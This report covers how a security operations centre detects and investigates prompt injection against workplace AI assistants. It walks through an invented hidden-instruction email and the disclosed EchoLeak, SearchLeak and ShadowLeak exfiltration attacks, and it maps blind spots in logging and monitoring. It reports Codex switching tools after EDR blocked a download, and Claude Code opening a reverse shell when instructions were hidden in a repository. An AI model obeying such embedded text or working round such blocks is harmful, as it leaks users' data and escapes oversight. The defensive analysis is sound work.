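# What a security operations centre can and cannot see when an AI assistant reads untrusted content

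## How an assistant handles a request, and what a security team normally records

A workplace AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers an employee's requests with the help of the organisation's own emails, documents and software. When it takes several steps on its own, people usually call it an agent. Much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written, such as a supplier's invoice, a job applicant's CV or a web page. A passage in that text can steer what the assistant does next. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates them, is responsible for noticing when this happens. Its tools keep detailed records of connections, programs, logins and files, but it is much less clear whether those records can show that a particular sentence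 in an email caused the language model to act.

### What the team collects

A SOC works mainly from logs, the records that machines and programs keep of their own activity. *Build an SOC*, guidance from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), lists servers, firewalls, web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems among the sources, and describes the task as investigating their output for anomalies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC (ITSAP.00.500)* names the people involved as security engineers, analysts, and threat hunters, who look for intruders that have not triggered an alarm.

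A SOC receives far more logs than anyone could read, so it usually relies on a security information and event management system (SIEM). According to the UK's NCSC, a SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules, and produces alerts for an analyst to triage. Correlating means, for instance, matching a login at 14:02 with a download by the same account at 14:03. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) adds that a well-configured SIEM holds a baseline of normal activity so that it can flag departures from it. Much of the work is tedious, such as reconciling different products' names for the same field, like "src_ip" and "sourceAddress", so that a rule will work across both.

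A SIEM can only raise an alert about events that reach it. If an organisation collects logs from ten of its twelve Active Directory servers (the Windows machines that handle logins), the SIEM will miss events recorded only on the other two. Some logs are also left out deliberately. The Australian guidance advises against storing every log in a SIEM, because high volumes make good rules harder to write and tend to give analysts too many false alarms. It recommends cheaper storage for logs that are of little use in spotting threats. An assistant's records of its own conversations could easily end up in that storage, where no detection rule would check them, though an investigator who knew to ask for them could still get them.

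The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* sets out which logs should go into a SIEM first. Its top category is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on a laptop or server and flags suspicious behaviour there. The table lists the main inputs, plus data loss prevention.

| Source | What it takes as input |
| --- | --- |
| EDR | Programs launched, recent commands, files downloaded or executed, services and scheduled tasks, network connections, domain names looked up |
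| Firewalls and routers | Connections allowed and denied; NetFlow, a summary of which addresses exchanged how much data and when |
| Web proxy | Web queries, and the results of inspecting encrypted traffic where the organisation decrypts it |
| Mail appliance | Reputation of the sending address and domain, sender, recipients, subject, attachment names |
| Identity logs | Successful and failed logins, tickets granting access to services, changes to accounts and groups |
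| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Handling of sensitive data in files, messages and uploads |

Unlike the others, DLP examines content, looking for things such as bank details or a "confidential" label. In a March 2026 post on the abuse of AI prompts, Microsoft says its DLP product logs interactions with sensitive data and can stop an AI tool from reading files without authorisation.

For email, the Australian list recommends sending subject lines and attachment names to the SIEM but does not include the message body. That is sensible for most purposes, since bodies are large and private. However, the SIEM may then have a complete record of an email's delivery but none of the body text that an assistant later reads.

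### How a request becomes an answer

Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs, describes a typical sequence. The user types a request. Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's emails, chats and documents, and adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, which generates a response. According to a Microsoft training page, Copilot next makes further calls to Graph, runs responsible-AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews, and generates commands. It then returns the response to the app.

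According to Microsoft, grounding can draw on emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything the user attaches, so a one-line request may reach the model with many pages the user has never opened. The model's context is everything it receives for one response: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the retrieved material and the results of any tools.

Copilot retrieves only data that the user already has permission to access. It also honours multifactor authentication and Conditional Access, the policies that restrict sign-in by device and circumstance. These controls check the user, the device and the user's right to open an item, but not who wrote the item or what its text might cause a model to do.

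A language model produces only text, so an assistant can open a file or fetch a web page only if another program acts on that text. The format that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models is one example. The developer lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model can write a structured request, known as a tool call, which gives the name of a weather function, then the city in a structured notation, and ends with a marker that signals a call. The surrounding software stops the model at that marker, runs the function, and appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the text so far. It then runs the model again on all of that text, and an agent is this same loop with more tools and more turns.

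### Why instructions and data arrive together

In OpenAI's format, every message is labelled with one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritise them in that order, so text returned by a tool has the lowest priority. But the model processes the labels and messages together as one sequence of tokens, which are short units of text that each have a number. For example, the marker that opens a message is token 200006, in the same sequence as the message's words.

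*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream in which role tags are meant to mark the boundaries. The tag on a tool result is meant to mark material that the model should use but never obey. The provider controls the tags and an outsider controls only the wording between them, but the tags work only as far as training has taught the model to respect them. The paper cites earlier studies in which researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often found the output unchanged.

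*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading because a language model does not separate instructions from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. A language model instead predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to give it less weight, and David C expects both measures to help but not to separate instructions from data completely. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

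An embedded instruction is text inside untrusted content that is worded so that the model may act on it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the assistant writes such text where the assistant will later process it, and relies on the model to treat it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic description of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, using text on a web page that could affect the model while staying invisible to the person viewing the page. They also listed email as a delivery route because they expected personal assistants to be reading it soon.

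The presence of an embedded instruction in the context does not mean an attack has succeeded. The model may not follow it, or may take the instructed action for an unrelated reason.

### An invented example

Suppose a finance employee asks her company's assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails. The assistant retrieves twelve messages. Eleven are routine, including a query about whether a balance is still outstanding. The twelfth looks like a payment reminder, but below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to consult the company's supplier accounts and then load a certain web address. The assistant opens a spreadsheet called "Supplier accounts.xlsx" and then requests an outside web address. A few seconds later, the employee receives a summary of her twelve emails.

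The company, emails and spreadsheet in this example are made up, but the premise is realistic enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports an invoice email with hidden text aimed at vendor payment details. The supplier in the example has no right to open the spreadsheet, but the employee does, and the assistant works with her permissions. In computer security, a privileged program that an outsider induces to act on their behalf has long been called a "confused deputy", and David C describes language models as "inherently" confused deputies.

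There are five points in this sequence at which some system could make a record.

1. Content arrives. The supplier's email reaches the company's mail system and lands in the employee's mailbox.
2. The software assembles the context. It selects twelve emails, extracts their text, hidden paragraph included, and joins it to the standing instructions and the employee's request.
3. The model computes. It turns that sequence of tokens into new text.
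4. The model calls a tool. The new text contains a structured request to open the spreadsheet, and later one to fetch the web address.
5. An effect occurs. A storage service opens the file, and a request leaves for the outside address.

Some of the listed steps repeat. If the assistant makes its calls one at a time, the model runs three times for this request. The first run ends with the call to open the spreadsheet. The software then adds the spreadsheet's contents to the context and runs the model again, and that run ends with the web request. The third run produces the summary. Each run has a longer context than the one before, and from the second run onwards the context contains both the company's account data and the supplier's hidden paragraph.

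Content can also arrive long before the assistant uses it. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, distinguish external sources, such as web pages and emails, from internal ones, such as a knowledge base or the assistant's stored memory of earlier conversations. An attacker's text can enter an internal source in one session and cause harm in another, so the first point may come long before the other four.

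The only effect of an injected instruction may be a changed answer. In a scenario from Microsoft's March 2026 post, a finance analyst follows a link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. The link has an instruction added after a "#" sign, the tool includes the full link in its prompt, and the summary is slanted against the article's subject. No file opens and no data leaves the company, but the analyst is left with a false impression that could affect a decision.

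Most of the inputs in the table above belong to the first and last points. The mail appliance records an arrival. EDR, firewalls, proxies and DLP mostly record effects, and identity logs record whose account was used. The middle three points lie inside the assistant's own software, which for a product like Copilot runs on the vendor's servers. Many agents write what researchers call a trajectory log, a sequence of the agent's observations and actions. David C suggests that developers consider logging the model's full input and output and its tool use. That would cover the second and fourth points well. For the third, it would record what the model received and produced, but not how the model weighed one passage against another.

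### Three questions for the analyst

Suppose the request to the outside address triggers an alert, and an analyst opens the case. She needs to find out what the assistant read, what it did, and why.

To establish what the assistant read, a security team needs to know which twelve emails were in its context, in which versions, and whether the hidden paragraph remained after the software extracted the text. The team also needs the provenance of each piece, which is the record of where it came from and how it got there. To establish what the assistant did, the team needs a record of its tool calls and their effects, in this case one file opened and one address requested.

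An assistant's prompts and its actions on the system are often recorded separately. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of existing tool. Some capture an agent's prompts and choice of tools, but can't follow what happens once a command starts other programs. Others capture every file access and system call, but none of the language that led to them. If an agent has read a malicious page and is now planting a backdoor, the first kind may report only that a script ran successfully, and the second only that a process wrote to a file. Zheng and colleagues built a system to join the two streams, which they present as a way to recover "the why behind the what". It does put the text and the action side by side, but a prompt that came before an action is not necessarily the reason for it.

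Why the assistant acted is the hardest of the three questions. In the example, the hidden paragraph is the obvious explanation for opening the spreadsheet, but the assistant may also have opened it because of the employee's own request or the supplier's question about a balance. A text's influence is how much its presence changed the probability of an action, and its authority is whether its source was entitled to direct that action. The payment reminder had no authority over the company's accounts, however much it influenced the assistant. The employee had the authority to have the spreadsheet opened, though her request may not have influenced the assistant to open it.

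## What network and endpoint tools see during a manipulated request

In the invented example, an analyst opened a case because the assistant's request to an outside web address triggered an alert. Whether a real SOC would get that alert depends largely on which machine sent the request. The request could come from the vendor's servers, the browser where the employee reads the answer, or a program on her laptop. Conventional tools watch the organisation's own machines and network, so the same hidden paragraph can leave plenty of evidence in one arrangement and hardly any in another.

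### The supplier email, tool by tool

Suppose the assistant runs on its vendor's servers, as Copilot does, and the same vendor hosts the company's email and files.

The email gateway logs the payment reminder's sender, subject and delivery time. The message has no attachment to scan, and the sender may be a genuine supplier whose mailbox an attacker has taken over. If the web address in the hidden paragraph is already on a blocklist, the gateway may stop the message, but a newly registered address will probably get through. Conventional gateway rules target malware, forged senders and known bad links, so they don't cover a request to consult a spreadsheet. Some products also scan for embedded instructions.

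EDR on the employee's laptop records a browser or office program connecting to the vendor, as it does during normal use. The assistant reads the spreadsheet from the vendor's storage and the model runs on the vendor's servers, so no program on the laptop opens the file and no new process starts there.

The web proxy logs the connection's destination, time and size. To read the contents, the company would need TLS inspection, in which the proxy decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. In a notice that itelio reposted as *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot transition to the cloud.microsoft domain*, Microsoft asks customers to exempt everything under cloud.microsoft from TLS decryption, packet inspection and network-level DLP. Microsoft says in its network guidance that inspection adds latency and can interfere with data integrity and security. It also alerts administrators when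 at least 30% of the Microsoft 365 requests from a location show signs of an intermediary.

A company can inspect the traffic anyway if it accepts the risk of reliability problems. If it follows the advice not to, its proxy log will contain a line for an approved service that the employee uses all day. That one line may cover many questions, because Copilot relies on WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions.

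Network DLP has the same difficulty with encryption. DLP on the laptop checks what the employee uploads, copies or attaches, but she did none of these. The account data went from storage to the model inside the vendor's service. DLP built into that service works better here because it can apply a rule when the assistant reads a file labelled confidential. However, the employee is allowed to ask about supplier accounts, and a rule that kept the assistant from reading any confidential file would also block a lot of legitimate work.

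The identity logs show that the employee signed in that morning and passed multifactor authentication. The attacker never signs in, so there is no failed password or unusual location to find. When the assistant opens the spreadsheet, the storage service checks her permissions, which are valid. If the record names only her account, it correctly shows whose permissions the assistant used, but an analyst could easily take it to mean that she opened the file herself. The vendor's audit log may show whether she or the assistant opened it.

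The remaining tool is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that compares an account's activity with its own past and with that of similar accounts. In this case, it records a finance employee's account opening a finance spreadsheet during working hours, which is normal for both that account and similar ones.

### EchoLeak: data leaves through the user's browser

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how security researchers at Aim Labs got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email from outside the organisation, which she did not have to open. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential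 data from the model's context. Her browser automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the data out.

Copilot's web page loads images only from approved hosts. One was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the researchers routed the image through it. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker.

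A customer's proxy could have logged only the first of those two connections. With TLS inspection, the log entry would have included the full image address, which contained both the attacker's server address and the stolen data. Without it, the entry would have shown only a connection to a Teams host, which would not stand out in a company with constant Teams traffic. EDR would have recorded a browser connecting to Microsoft. The email gateway would have logged the delivery of a text-only message, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes would pass an ordinary spam filter. The paper adds that the employee would have noticed a broken image at most, because the email told Copilot not to cite that email as a source.

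Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Few customers could have checked this, because they would have had to search months of decrypted proxy logs for unusual requests to Teams. Reddy and Gujral's account is limited because they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

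### SearchLeak: an instruction in a link

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported another way to get data out of Copilot through the browser. Varonis, a data security company, found that a link to Copilot's enterprise search page could carry instructions in place of a search query. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions and searched her mailbox. It then began writing an answer with an image whose address contained the title of one of her emails, which in the demonstration included a security code. The browser requested the image from Bing, another approved host, and Bing's server fetched the attacker's address.

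Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the report as a research demonstration with no known exploitation. The Next Web noted that the link led to a real Microsoft domain, so URL filters were unlikely to flag it.

SearchLeak would have left more for a customer to find than EchoLeak, because the link contained the whole instruction. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot Search links that contain HTML or directions to put data in image addresses. ThaiCERT also suggests looking for abnormal connections to Bing's image services. The first check is difficult for a company that follows Microsoft's advice not to decrypt traffic to cloud.microsoft. The search page is under that domain, so the company's proxy would log the host without the query. The company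 would need to get the link from the browser, or from the mail system if the attacker had emailed it, though Varonis points out that it could equally have come through Slack or WhatsApp. Bing is outside cloud.microsoft, so a proxy that decrypts general web traffic could have recorded the image request in full.

SearchLeak also makes the record of who made a request more misleading. In EchoLeak the outsider's instruction was in an email, separate from the employee's own request, whereas in SearchLeak it entered Copilot as the employee's own search. A log of user prompts might attribute the instruction to her without showing that she had clicked a link and typed nothing. Varonis says the attacker in effect inherits the victim's access without ever authenticating.

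### ShadowLeak: data leaves from the vendor's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Deep Research when it is connected to Gmail. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that also held a message from HR. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, Deep Research read both. It took an employee's name and address from the HR message and opened a web address on the researchers' server with those details attached.

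The agent's browsing tool runs in OpenAI's cloud, so the request went directly from OpenAI to the researchers. The employee's browser did not load an image or contact an intermediate host. Radware notes that it would have made no difference if the customer had strictly filtered outside addresses, because the request never crossed the customer's network. The customer's tools could have logged the employee's connection to ChatGPT and, with TLS inspection, her question and the finished report. The email would still have been in the mailbox, but a SOC would have needed a reason to look for it.

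Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Like the two Copilot attacks, this attack was a demonstration. In the technical version of *ShadowLeak*, Radware claims a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not give the number of runs. In its shorter advisory, Radware says a simpler version of the email worked about half the time. Radware sells security products, and when it published, it was inviting customers to try one designed to protect agents. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* confirms the dates of the report and the fix, but relies on Radware for how the attack worked.

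An attack's route matters more here than its success rate, and the route depends on where the browsing tool runs. The table compares the traces each attack could have left in a customer's own logs and excludes anything the vendors recorded.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ShadowLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the instruction arrived | Email | Link, through any channel | Email |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link | Asked for research on her emails |
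| Route of the data | Browser to Teams service to attacker | Browser to Bing to attacker | OpenAI's servers to attacker |
| Proxy log without decryption | Connections to Copilot and a Teams host | Connections to Copilot and Bing | Connection to ChatGPT |
| Added by decryption | Image address, including the data | The instruction, and the image address with the data | The question and the report, but not the request to the attacker |
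| EDR | Browser traffic | Browser traffic | Browser traffic |

Radware recommends continuously monitoring an agent's actions to check that they match the user's goals. A Deep Research customer could not have done this with its own tools, because the actions took place on OpenAI's servers.

### An assistant on the employee's own computer

Some assistants run partly on the user's machine. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor send text to a remote model but run commands and open files locally. If the finance employee's assistant worked like this, EDR could record the events that were missing in the cloud version: which program opened "Supplier accounts.xlsx", what started that program, and which outside address it contacted a few seconds later.

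The reason for the agent's actions would still be missing, as it was from the system-call records that Zheng and colleagues described. In *ADR* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues, most of them at Uber, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a Jira ticket (an item in a work-tracking system). The agent reads the machine's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, and makes a web request. Anyone who can see both the user's request and the agent's actions can tell that they do not match. EDR alone records only the actions, and a developer's tools read SSH keys for good reasons every day. Uber responded by collecting the agents' own session records from employees' machines.

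The number of events adds to the difficulty. In an example from Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, a developer saw one response from a coding agent while the operating system recorded 64 program launches and several outbound connections. Many such events also look hostile. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of endpoint data from June 2026 and counted the machines on which coding agents had triggered Sophos' blocking rules. Rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of these hits, and rules about executing programs for 28.8%.

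In one of the Sophos cases, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and EDR blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another such tool, which EDR also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder. In another case, Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not tell why because it did not have the script's contents. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass and does not say how many machines it covered, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cause false alarms. They do show that a SOC will have to decide which of these rules to relax. Any exception for a trusted agent will also apply when an outsider's text is steering that agent.

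In a case from July 2026, Elastic, which makes SIEM and EDR software, found unusual activity under Claude Code on a developer's Mac. Shells started by the agent logged in to a web application through a temporary public address. They then opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed settings to keep the tunnel running after a restart. Several of Elastic's rules fired, and its analysts rebuilt the sequence in detail. They still could not tell whether the developer was using the agent to set up remote access to a dashboard or the activity was something more serious. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts and record both explanations. It reports no evidence of prompt injection, but these logs could have looked the same if a web page or code file had instructed the agent to take those steps.

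A SOC also has to know that an agent is present. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers agents that employees run without approval, including short scripts that call a model but aren't part of a recognised product. Its detector uses information Windows already keeps about running programs, open connections, recent domain lookups, settings and files. Each of these signals is ambiguous alone, so the detector combines them. The combination can show that a program is an agent, but not what the agent has been reading.

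### When the effects are enough

A SOC can notice that something harmful happened without knowing why an assistant acted. CyberScoop's *Why transparent AI agents matter more than you think* argues that UEBA and network detection and response (NDR), which looks for suspicious patterns in traffic, can catch a manipulated agent after the injection has succeeded. The article is commentary without measurements, but one of its examples supports the argument. Researchers at Mozilla hid instructions in ordinary-looking code repositories. While working on those repositories, Claude Code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Security teams were writing rules for reverse shells long before coding agents existed, and those rules do not depend on who or what opened the connection.

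These tools can also catch unusual volume. An assistant that suddenly copies thousands of files would stand out against most accounts' histories, provided the SOC receives the file-access records. But the disclosed attacks did not need to take nearly that much. SearchLeak's demonstration took the title of an email, and ShadowLeak's took a name and an address, each a few dozen characters. Assistants may also make volume a weaker signal over time, since an employee who regularly asks one to search all her documents will have a much busier baseline than a colleague who opens files by hand.

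A new destination is often a stronger sign of manipulation. With a local assistant, the supplier attack would connect to a domain the company had never contacted, seconds after the assistant opened the accounts, and a SIEM rule could link the two events. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, though, the company's network carried only traffic to Microsoft, and in ShadowLeak it did not carry the request at all. Detection by effect works only if the harmful step crosses a machine or network that the company monitors, in a form its tools can read.

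Even where that holds, the rule has to be precise, because assistants routinely open files and fetch new web pages. Uber's system handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce more than 100 false alarms daily, and the SOC would probably switch it off.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that detectors should look at incoming text instead. Write G for the attacker's objective, P for the text that reaches the assistant and L for the logs of what follows. If the objective affects the logs only through the text, then

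I(G; L) ≤ I(G; P),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Each step between the text and the logs can lose information about the attacker's goal, and none can add any. In the supplier example, the hidden paragraph spells out the plan, whereas the logs contain a file access and a web request that fit many plans.

The inequality describes how much information is available, not how much of it a detector can extract, and a well-disguised instruction may be harder to recognise than a reverse shell. A SOC also reads the logs with outside knowledge, such as a list of domains from earlier attacks. Even if the company had found the hidden paragraph in the employee's mailbox, it would still have needed records of the file access and web request to know whether it had lost anything.

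## What the assistants' own logs record

Most of what the company's tools missed in the supplier example happened inside the vendor's software, where the vendor can log it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes Claude) all give business customers access to logs of what their assistants did. These logs differ a lot in content. Microsoft's audit record identifies the emails that Copilot accessed, while the exports from OpenAI and Anthropic can include the text that a tool returned to the model.

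### Microsoft's audit record, field by field

When an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft automatically creates an audit record called CopilotInteraction, provided the organisation has auditing switched on. Administrators can search these records in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal. Each record contains the user, the time, the app and several fields about the exchange itself.

The Messages field has an entry for each prompt and each response. Each entry has an ID and a flag called isPrompt, which is true for the employee's message and false for Copilot's. There is also a Size field, which Microsoft says it does not currently use. No field contains the text of either message.

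AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request. Each entry can include the item's ID, name, type and location. Action gives the kind of access, usually read, create or modify, and Status shows whether it succeeded. SensitivityLabelId identifies any label the organisation has put on the item, such as "Confidential", by a long code that someone has to look up. If a policy blocked or restricted the access, PolicyDetails can name the policy and the rule.

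The meaning of "accessed" is not entirely clear. Microsoft defines the list as everything Copilot accessed in response to the request, but its *Copilot interaction events overview* defines it as the files and documents Copilot used to respond. Neither definition makes clear whether the list would include an item that a search opens but whose text never reaches the model.

A separate field, Contexts, describes where the employee was working. In one of Microsoft's two sample records, someone uses Copilot in Word with a file called "AboutElephants.docx" open. The file appears under Contexts, but AccessedResources is empty. An analyst who searched only AccessedResources for that file would not find the record.

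AISystemPlugin lists the plugins enabled for the interaction, with a name, ID and version for each. An ID of "BingWebSearch" means Copilot used the public web through Bing. Microsoft does not describe a field for the search terms. AccessedResources has a field for an item's address, but Microsoft's examples are SharePoint sites and file paths, so it is unclear whether an outside web page would appear there.

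The ModelTransparencyDetails field can hold the model's provider, name and version. In one of the two sample records the field is empty, and in the other it contains only a name, "DEEP_LEO". Both records are from December 2023, so newer ones may be more complete.

### The two attack flags

The JailbreakDetected and XPIADetected fields record the results of automated checks for attacks. JailbreakDetected is attached to a prompt in Messages and is true if Microsoft detected an attempt to get around the model's rules in that prompt. XPIADetected is attached to an item in AccessedResources and is true if a check found an indirect prompt injection in that item. XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection.

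XPIADetected records a classifier's result for an email or file, and does not show whether the model followed the text. If the flag is true for the payment reminder, the model may have followed the hidden paragraph, ignored it or never received it. Microsoft's definition does not specify whether Copilot removes flagged text before passing the email to the model. If the flag is false, the email may be harmless or the classifier may have missed the attack. The flag can also be missing, as it is in Microsoft's example of an AccessedResources entry, and the documentation does not specify whether that means "nothing found" or "not checked".

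The record also has no field for the passage that triggered the check or for the classifier's confidence. A SOC can build alerts on the flag, but an analyst investigating one still has to read the flagged email, including any text that is invisible on screen.

The relevant flag depends on how the attacker's text arrived. For EchoLeak's email, it would be XPIADetected. If a check had caught SearchLeak's link, the log might well have shown JailbreakDetected on the employee's prompt, which would look as if she had misused the assistant.

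The formal schema in Microsoft's overview includes neither flag. A company that wrote its SIEM rules from that schema would have to add both fields before it could search for them.

### Where Microsoft keeps the words

Microsoft's documentation can give different impressions of whether the audit log contains the conversation. Its guidance on Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks that span several apps, states that the unified audit log captures prompts and responses. The more exact documentation for Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, states that the audit log contains only the conversation thread's ID and that Microsoft saves the text separately.

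Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. Staff with access to eDiscovery, a search tool for gathering evidence for legal cases, can select that mailbox and filter it for Copilot activity. For Copilot Cowork, the search also covers scheduled prompts, uploaded files that Microsoft has kept, and documents the agent created.

Compliance staff can also view prompts and responses in the activity explorer of Data Security Posture Management for AI, a part of Purview, if the right permissions and policies are in place, according to Microsoft. A third route is an export interface that lets a company's own software fetch prompts, responses and the resources Copilot accessed. Microsoft says the software needs the AiEnterpriseInteraction.Read.All permission, which only an administrator can approve.

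A SOC analyst may have none of these rights. If her SIEM receives only audit records, she can see the prompt's ID and that the finance employee sent it at 09:12, but she needs a colleague in compliance or a separate permission to read it. There are good reasons for this split, since employees ask assistants about their health, pay and managers, but it slows down investigations.

The text may also have been deleted, because Microsoft lets a company set a retention policy of zero days for Copilot conversations. The audit record then remains without the text it refers to. Even if the company keeps the text, the stored conversation contains only what the employee typed and what Copilot answered. None of these routes is described as returning the full context, which would include the standing instructions and the extracted text of all twelve emails.

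### The supplier request as an audit record

The table shows a CopilotInteraction record for the invented example, assuming that Copilot handled the request and the attack classifier recognised the hidden paragraph. It uses Microsoft's field names with made-up values.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| CreationTime | 5 October 2026, 09:12:40 |
| UserId | The finance employee's account |
| AppHost | BizChat, the value for Copilot's general chat |
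| ThreadId | An ID for the conversation |
| Messages | Two IDs, one for the prompt and one for the response; JailbreakDetected false |
| AccessedResources, emails | Twelve entries with email IDs; Action "Read"; XPIADetected true for the payment reminder |
| AccessedResources, file | "Supplier accounts.xlsx"; Action "Read"; Status success; the code for "Confidential" |
| AISystemPlugin | Name, ID and version of the web tool, if it is a plugin |
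| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's provider, name and version |

From this, the analyst can work out much of what the assistant read. She has the IDs of the twelve emails and can retrieve any that are still in the mailbox. For the spreadsheet, she has the file's ID but no version number, so if a colleague has edited it since, she needs SharePoint's history to find out what it contained that morning. She also cannot confirm that the hidden paragraph was still present after Copilot extracted the email's text. The XPIADetected flag makes this likely, since the classifier presumably found the paragraph in some form of that text.

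The record is less useful for working out what the assistant did. It shows that Copilot read the spreadsheet while serving this request, which the identity logs could not show. But entries in AccessedResources have no individual timestamps, so the analyst can't tell whether Copilot opened the spreadsheet before or after it read the payment reminder. A file that Copilot's ordinary search retrieved could look the same as one the model requested with a tool call. The record may also omit the web address that set off the original alert.

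The record contains both the flagged email and the opened spreadsheet, which is a good lead but doesn't establish why Copilot opened the spreadsheet. The entries would be the same if Copilot had ignored the hidden paragraph and opened it to answer the genuine supplier's question about a balance.

### OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform

ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can export logs through OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform. The logs cover logins, administrative changes, conversations, connected apps and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI writes these events to files that nobody can alter, and the customer's software downloads the files by event type and time (OpenAI, 2025).

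Elastic, which publishes software to load these files into its SIEM, provides the fullest public list of what they contain. A conversation event includes the text of a message, its author, the tools ChatGPT used for the response and any web addresses the response cited. Elastic copies the user's message into a field that it defines as the chat history given to the model, but in its sample event that field contains only one line, a request to draft a release note. The event does not reproduce everything in the model's context.

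The app log covers requests that ChatGPT sends to connected apps, such as Slack or a mail service, and the responses it gets back. In Elastic's sample, ChatGPT sends Slack a query for up to 20 messages posted in a general channel since 14 July 2026. The log records the exact query, the time, the user and the conversation ID. A matching response event has a field for the app's raw output.

Suppose the finance employee had used ChatGPT with her mail and files connected. If the mail app returned the whole body of the payment reminder, its response event could contain the full text, including the hidden paragraph. A later request event would show ChatGPT's request for "Supplier accounts.xlsx". Both events have timestamps and the same conversation ID, so an analyst could put them in order, which Microsoft's record does not allow.

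Requests to outside web addresses are harder to trace when ChatGPT's built-in browsing tool makes them. The conversation event lists the names of the tools used and the addresses cited in the response. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the agent has no reason to cite the attacker's address, so the event might show only that a web tool ran.

The coding agent Codex logs prompts, responses, tool inputs and results, and whether someone approved or denied a suggested tool call. One sample event lists the model as gpt-5.1-codex-max and counts 600 tokens of reasoning, the working text a model produces before its answer, but Elastic lists no field for the reasoning text.

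Agents that a company builds in ChatGPT have an additional log. Its fields include a snapshot of the agent's standing instructions, the parts of its memory it used, and the schedule or outside trigger that started a run. The log can record an agent as the actor and show who delegated the work to it. That would help in the supplier example, where the identity logs could show only the employee.

According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, while an owner or an administrator can grant access to other categories, such as the app log. A company could therefore let its SOC see app activity without giving it access to employees' conversations. However, an app log with raw outputs can still contain the emails and chat messages that the assistant retrieved.

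OpenAI released the conversation logs in their current form on 5 March 2026 and removed the older route on 5 June, so companies whose software still relied on it had to switch. Among its partners' products, OpenAI lists only Relativity, which makes legal search software, as supporting the new logs. Elastic's documentation also includes them, in a first release numbered 0.1.0.

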